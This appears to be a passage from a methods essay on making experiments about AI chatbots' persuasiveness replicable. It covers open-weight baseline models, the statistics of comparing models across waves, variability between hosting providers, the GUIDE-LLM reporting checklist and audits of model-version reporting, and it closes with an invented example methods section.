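Without the baseline, the team would probably report that the successor was 3.2 points more persuasive than the old model. But the baseline became 1.0 point more persuasive although its weights hadn't changed, which suggests that people had become easier to persuade. After subtracting that 1.0 point, the team estimates that the successor is 2.2 points more persuasive.

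The estimate is still quite uncertain. The control group cancels out when the team subtracts one effect from the other within a wave, so the 2.2 depends on four averages, one for each model in each wave. If they are independent and each has a standard error of 0.6 points, the standard error of the adjusted estimate is

√(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.6²) = 1.2 points.

The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.6. The successor may be much more persuasive than the old model or no more persuasive at all. (The interval is also far too wide to show that the two models are equivalent.)

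The unadjusted rise looks more convincing. It also depends on four averages, one for each of the two closed models and the two control groups. If the control groups' averages are as precise as the others, the unadjusted rise also has a standard error of 1.2, and its interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6. In this example, the baseline lowers the estimate without making it less precise, which weakens the evidence for a more persuasive successor.

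Recruiting more people for wave 2 would help only up to a point, because the two wave 1 averages alone contribute a standard error of about 0.85 points. If the true improvement were 2.2 points, the chance of a significant result would be only about 74%, even with an unlimited number of people in wave 2. The wave 1 team therefore has to make both arms large while the closed model still exists.

### When people don't change equally

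The adjustment assumes that the change in people affects both models equally. Write *E*(*m*, *t*) for the effect of model *m* in wave *t*. The team wants to compare the successor and the old model on the people of wave 2, but it can't measure *E*(old, 2) because the old model is gone. It estimates the missing number as

*E*(old, 2) = *E*(old, 1) + [*E*(baseline, 2) − *E*(baseline, 1)] = 8.6 + (7.0 − 6.0) = 9.6.

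Subtracting this from the successor's 11.8 gives an advantage of 2.2 points. If the old model's effect would really have risen by 2 points, the advantage is only 1.2.

The change might be proportional. The baseline's effect rose by a sixth, from 6.0 to 7.0. If the old model's effect would also have risen by a sixth, it would have been about 10.0 in wave 2, and the successor's advantage would be 1.8 points instead of 2.2. The team can't tell from one baseline which estimate is right, so it should report both.

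People may also respond differently to the two kinds of model as they get used to AI. In the study with five versions of Llama, participants found the warm versions 0.17 points less engaging with each session and the cold ones 0.19 points more engaging. The warm versions' lead fell from 11 points to 4 over twenty sessions. A team that used a cold version to adjust for changes in people's response to a warm one would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

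That result concerns engagement during a month of repeated use, not persuasion over several years. Participants' ratings of the models' helpfulness stayed stable, so the assumption can fail for one outcome and hold for another. The assumption is probably safest for a short persuasion experiment whose baseline resembles the closed model, and riskiest for a study of companionship.

The open model's ageing causes a more predictable error. If the model now seems clumsy or out of date, it would lose some of its effect for reasons that don't apply equally to the retired closed model, especially if the closed model was better at improvising. The team would then overestimate how much harder the public had become to persuade and give the successor too much credit. The team can reduce this error by including issues that have changed little and analysing them separately.

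A second baseline partly tests the assumption of equal change. If a small and a large open model both gain about one point between waves, the assumption looks more plausible. If one gains two points and the other loses one, the team shouldn't adjust a third model by either amount. But with standard errors like those in the example, chance alone could easily produce such a pattern.

### Cost, capability and ageing

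The largest extra cost is often recruiting participants. Suppose a team assigns 1,000 people to a closed model and 1,000 to a control group. If it adds an open-weight arm and splits the same 2,000 people equally among the three, the standard error of the closed model's effect rises by about 22%. To keep the original precision, the team would need to recruit another 1,000 people.

The cost of computing depends on the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. The largest Llama model in Hackenburg's experiments has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes. Storing either is cheap, but the larger model needs at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights while people chat with it.

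A smaller model is cheaper to run but may be too weak to use as a baseline. If it moves opinion by only half a point, the team will hardly be able to tell if people become harder to persuade. A pilot should therefore check that the baseline has a clear effect and follows the study's instructions. The baseline doesn't have to match the closed model, since the adjustment depends on how the gap between the two changes.

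Researchers who train a small model to persuade better may end up depending on a closed model again. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. But to choose Llama's replies, they used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service. A later team could still have Llama but lose access to that version of GPT-4o, so plain Llama is the better choice for a lasting baseline.

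Velez and colleagues also used a closed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check whether the chatbot's remarks about basic income sounded natural. The platform removed a closing paragraph if the remark in it seemed forced, so a team that kept only the DeepSeek weights couldn't reproduce exactly what participants saw.

No baseline will stay useful forever, but researchers can replace one gradually. Suppose model A is the baseline in waves 1 and 2, and model B is the baseline in waves 2 and 3. The team can measure the gap between A and B on the same people in wave 2 and use it to connect wave 1 to wave 3. That comparison depends on six averages instead of four, so with the standard errors from the example, its standard error would rise from 1.2 points to about 1.5. Replacing the baseline too often would therefore bring back some of the difficulty of comparing waves.

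### One open model on many hosts

A team without the hardware to run an open-weight model can rent access to one, but it may not get the same model each time. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested this through OpenRouter, which can send requests for the same model to different hosting companies. They used eight open models, on 33 hosts, to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware.

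Even with the temperature at zero, the share of sentences that received the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92% across models. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible. Results differed between hosts, but for five of the eight models most of the variation occurred within individual hosts, so choosing one host wouldn't have removed it.

Li and colleagues list several ways hosts can change a model, including compressing its weights, limiting the length of a conversation and adding safety layers. These changes can affect how well and how consistently the model performs. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got different scores on the same mathematics exam depending on the host, even when the testers averaged 32 attempts.

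The baseline model's general behaviour needs to stay the same between waves. Random variation between its replies isn't a serious problem, because every participant in a persuasion experiment gets a different conversation anyway. In the worked example, suppose the wave 1 host used compressed weights that made the baseline one point less persuasive, and the wave 2 host used the full weights. The baseline's measured effect would rise from 6.0 to 7.0 even if people hadn't changed. Subtracting that one-point rise would reduce the team's correct estimate of 3.2 to 2.2.

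The safest approach is to run the baseline on hardware the team controls, with the stored weights and the same software. If the team has to rent access to a hosted model, it should choose one host, turn off automatic routing, and compare the host's replies with those from its own copy. The tests for changed models work especially well here because the team can generate its own reference replies at any time. A small run of the stored copy on a rented machine for an afternoon would be enough to produce them.

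### Shared hosting for research

Few psychology departments could run a 405-billion-parameter model for thousands of participants, so sharing the work makes sense. Hackenburg's team used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded research computer at the University of Bristol. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European service, eDIF, which let researchers use open-weight models and examine their internal activity for free. They also recommend commercial hosting, such as Hugging Face's, as a cheap alternative.

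They say all of these options solve the problem of unstable versions, which seems too optimistic for commercial hosts. Higton's results show that fixing the temperature and specifying the model by name aren't enough to get consistent output. Hosts can also withdraw a model, as Sarkar found.

A research host could do better by keeping a short list of baseline models and promising to run each one for at least ten years. It would have to keep each model's weights, software and settings together, and run the old and new set-ups side by side before changing any part. It would also need to reply quickly to hundreds of participants at once and protect what they disclose. A service designed for studying a model's internal activity may not meet these requirements.

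The list of baseline models should be short because a baseline becomes more useful as more teams adopt it. If fifty teams each choose a different open model, nobody can directly compare their studies, even though each one is repeatable. Two or three widely used models, including one small enough for a team to run by itself, would probably be enough.

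## Reporting the model version and settings

A later team can make good use of archived transcripts, a pinned snapshot or an open-weight baseline only if it knows which model and settings the original team used. Suppose the only description of the model in a paper is that participants "talked to ChatGPT in April 2025". OpenAI served at least two versions of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that month, one of them with two different system prompts. The researchers might also have used the API and written "ChatGPT" out of habit. A replicator would therefore know very little about the treatment beyond the company and the month.

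People who combine studies have the same problem. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected that "GPT-4" had referred to several snapshots that behaved differently during the period covered by a meta-analysis on mental health care, which makes its pooled estimates harder to trust. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that the label was ambiguous, but said they had grouped the models as closely as they could from what the original studies reported. Nobody can work out years later which snapshot a study used if its researchers didn't record it.

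### How experts chose the GUIDE-LLM items

GUIDE-LLM is a checklist for behavioural and social scientists who use language models in their research. Feuerriegel and colleagues published it in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. They developed it through a Delphi study, in which experts judge a list of proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the list in between.

A core team of ten researchers wrote 29 candidate items, drawing on earlier studies and checklists. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item from −2 ("strongly exclude") to +2 ("strongly include"). The team dropped an item on environmental impact, the only one with a negative average, and merged six others into related items. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each of the remaining 22 items. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes (at least 54) to pass. Fourteen items passed, and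 the team kept the other eight as optional items in the online version.

The table shows the items that matter most for replicating studies of influence.

| Item | Votes to include | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, exact version and date of access | 100% | Core |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Core |
| Settings, such as temperature | 93.8% | Core |
| System-wide instructions | 87.5% | Core |
| Type of access (API, web or local) and whether requests formed one conversation | 85.0% | Core |
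| Shared code | 85.0% | Core |
| Memory across sessions | 78.8% | Core |
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% | Optional |
| Reason for choosing the model | 53.8% | Optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8% | Optional |

The other seven core items cover the model's purpose in the study, human oversight, customisation, personal data, human checks of the output, post-processing and competing interests.

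### Filling in the core items

The checklist's template, *GUIDE-LLM*, tells authors to give a model's full name, such as GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17, rather than a label such as "GPT-4". The date of access matters most when a model has no dated name. For example, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment that used gpt-5.6-terra, for which OpenAI offers no dated name. Fieldwork dates would let a reader check whether OpenAI announced any changes to the model during the study.

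Settings include temperature, reasoning effort and maximum reply length. Researchers also report whether the model could draw on memory of earlier sessions, which may be the most important setting in a month-long study of reliance. Researchers who used a consumer app can report their own instructions but usually have to write that the provider's instructions are unknown.

Authors should also describe how they refined their prompts, and whether they planned the changes or made them after seeing early results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend summarizing the prompt variants a team tested. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a prompt was an ordinary one or the most persuasive of twenty. A replicator who writes a new prompt for a successor model might get a smaller effect only because the original team searched harder for a good prompt.

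Shared code can show details that a short description leaves out. In the gpt-5.6-terra experiment, participants' messages went from the survey to the researchers' own server and then to OpenAI. Some participants had learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but the server never received information about who had, so the model couldn't adapt its arguments to it. With the code, another team could copy this setup exactly.

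*How to use GUIDE-LLM* recommends completing the checklist during the research, because authors can easily overlook versions and settings later. Authors may write "N/A" where an item doesn't apply, and they attach the completed checklist to their paper as a supplement.

### Should the optional items be compulsory?

Transcripts got 53 votes out of 80, one short of the threshold. Feuerriegel and colleagues didn't formally collect reasons, but several experts told them informally that they had voted against items because they wanted a short list that would suit most studies, not because they thought the items unimportant. Some items seemed valuable only in certain contexts or already covered by procedures such as ethics review. The second round also had no option to abstain, so experts had to vote even on items outside their field.

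These are good reasons for leaving transcripts out of a general checklist, since a researcher who uses a model to label speeches has no conversations to share. They don't apply to a persuasion experiment with live dialogue, where the transcripts are the only full record of the treatment. Feuerriegel and colleagues say that particular disciplines may need to add their own items.

Privacy is a reason not to publish every transcript, but authors can still complete the template's item on sharing them by answering "no" and explaining why. If journals made the item compulsory for influence studies, a team with sensitive conversations would only have to write a sentence about them.

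Giving the reason for choosing a model takes just as little effort. If a team tried three models in a pilot and kept the one that refused least often, the results would describe an unusually compliant model. Readers should know that before they apply the results to chatbots in general.

Comparison with other models is harder to require. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers for leading software engineering conferences. Only 29% considered such comparisons essential, though another 61% considered them desirable. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasion rate in one chat condition was 20.3 percentage points higher with Claude Opus 4.5 than with GPT-5.2 (95% interval 5.3 to 35.4). A team that used only one of these models would have missed this difference, although the study had too few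 people per model to confirm it. A sensible rule would require authors to state whether they compared models, but would not require the comparison itself.

Some researchers think detailed reporting has already gone too far. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) describes the views of human-computer interaction researchers, many of whom aim for "soft reproducibility", meaning that someone else could recreate the interaction with another model and a similar amount of work on the prompts. They consider exhaustive reporting disproportionate when the model is a minor part of a system. Five of them had deliberately played down the model in their papers, partly because they feared dismissive reviews.

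Soft reproducibility is a reasonable aim for work on a new kind of interface, but it isn't enough for a persuasion experiment, where a similar conversation with another model can produce a different effect. The fear of dismissive reviews still deserves attention, because a reporting rule will work badly if reviewers punish authors for honest answers such as "one closed model, since retired".

### Medical guidelines and journal rules

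Medical researchers have a longer guideline, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025). It lists 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every kind of study. Feuerriegel and colleagues say that TRIPOD-LLM covers model versions, but that many of its items concern medical matters such as the patient population and the model's place in a patient's care. They say it isn't designed for studies in which conversations with a model are meant to change people's beliefs.

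Journals often write their rules about software versions with ordinary statistical programs in mind. The replication guidelines of Political Analysis (2025) require authors to list the software and packages they used, with version numbers. An author could follow such a rule by giving the version of the Python library that sent requests to OpenAI, but omit the model snapshot that generated the responses.

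The economics data editor Vilhuber advises researchers to document the specific model version and strongly discourages using default or "latest" models, because they harm reproducibility even in the short term. He also advises keeping intermediate responses, which in a live experiment would include the chatbot's side of the transcripts. These recommendations are not conditions of publication.

### How often studies name the version

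Several teams have counted how often published papers report the model version and settings. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers research in radiology, and *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* covers studies of physical therapy and related care. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers tests of what models can do in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and cites an audit by Ko and colleagues of papers in leading medical journals.

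| Audit | Studies | Gave the version | Gave the date of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korn and colleagues | 286 in software engineering | 16.4% | No figure |
| Suh and colleagues | 246 in radiology | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* | 43 in rehabilitation | 76.7% | 18.6% |
| Ko and colleagues | 159 in medicine | 96.9% | 50.9% |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | About 4,760 in several fields | No figure | 18.4% |

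The share of studies that reported a model version ranges from 16% to 97% across the audits, probably in part because the audits counted different things. Korn and colleagues accepted only a date or a specific snapshot, so "gpt-3.5" didn't count. The rehabilitation review counted any study that identified "an exact model or version". Ko and colleagues looked only at journals in the top tenth of their field, where editors may be stricter.

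Korn and colleagues found that 82% of the reviewers they surveyed called the exact model version essential, about five times the share of papers that reported it. The researchers suggest that some authors may not know that a provider can update a model without renaming it, while others may think the differences are negligible.

None of these audits covers persuasion or reliance experiments as a group. The closest evidence is *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies of chatbots that hold longer conversations. None of the eight studies gave its full prompts, and only one reported a system prompt.

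Publishing a guideline may not be enough to change this. Suh and colleagues compared papers from before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared online in July 2024. The share that gave an exact version rose only from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But the later papers all came out by the end of 2024, so many of their authors had probably finished writing before the guideline appeared. Gringras and Salahshoor want editors and reviewers to enforce reporting standards and funders to make them a condition of grants. This seems more promising than another checklist, because an editor can return a paper that identifies the model only as "ChatGPT" while its authors still have their records.

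### A model methods section

A report on a live-dialogue experiment also needs the fieldwork dates for each arm, the refusal rates, any announced shutdown date and any changes the team noticed in the model. None of these were among the 29 candidate items. The following example, for an invented experiment on support for a road toll, covers all 14 core items, the three optional ones discussed above and these four additions.

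> Language models delivered the treatment, and participants saw the replies without human review. In the closed-model arm, 733 people discussed the toll with OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-11-20 through the Chat Completions API. In the open-weight arm, 731 people discussed it with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the team downloaded on 2 September 2026 (source link and file hash in the supplement) and ran at 16-bit precision on its own server. The 736 people in the control arm talked to the same Llama model about cooking. The closed-model arm ran from 19 October to 6 November 2026. The other two started on 21 October because the Llama server was down for the first two days, so the analysis leaves out 79 people who talked to GPT-4o on those days. The team chose GPT-4o to allow comparison with earlier studies and Llama so that others can rerun the model, and it tested no other models. Both models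 ran at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1, with a limit of 400 tokens per reply and no fixed seed. Neither had web search, other tools, additional training or memory of other sessions. The program requested one reply to each message, sent the whole conversation every time, removed formatting symbols from replies and resent 31 failed requests. The supplement contains the exact prompts, including the system prompts, and the three earlier versions that the team piloted. OpenAI may have applied instructions or filters that the team could not see. The API returned the requested model name every time. Daily test prompts for GPT-4o produced one warning, on 29 October, which an immediate second check did not confirm. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut GPT-4o down on 14 January 2027. Two research assistants read all 1,464 conversations about the toll and agreed on 97% of them.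 GPT-4o refused to argue for the toll, or argued against it, in 2.0% of its conversations (15 people), and Llama did so in 0.5% (4 people); the analysis includes these participants. Participants agreed that OpenAI could process their messages, and the team asked them not to give names. The code is public (link). The transcripts are not, because some participants described their finances, but approved researchers can apply to read them (link). No member of the team has funding from, or other ties to, a company with an interest in language models.

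This takes up less than a page, and most of it could go in a supplement. The separate dates for each arm matter because "October to November 2026" would have hidden the two days when only one arm was running. Another team can see from the shutdown date that it has about ten weeks from the end of fieldwork to attempt an exact replication.

### What a full report can't do

Good records can reveal mistakes after a study ends. Sarkar audited his own study of how consistently models describe the structure of instructions. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions he checked still had strong support, and he found every failure using records he already had. Even with these records, he could not rerun the models that his hosting service had withdrawn.

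If two studies used different models and got different results, full reporting lets readers see that the model may explain the difference, but they can't test that explanation without access to the older model.

More detailed records don't let researchers rerun a model that has been retired or changed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends recording OpenAI's system fingerprint, but notes that researchers can use it only to detect a change. They can't use an old fingerprint to restore the earlier configuration. After 14 January 2027, a reader of the invented road-toll study will know exactly which GPT-4o snapshot the team used, but will be able to rerun only the two arms that used Llama.
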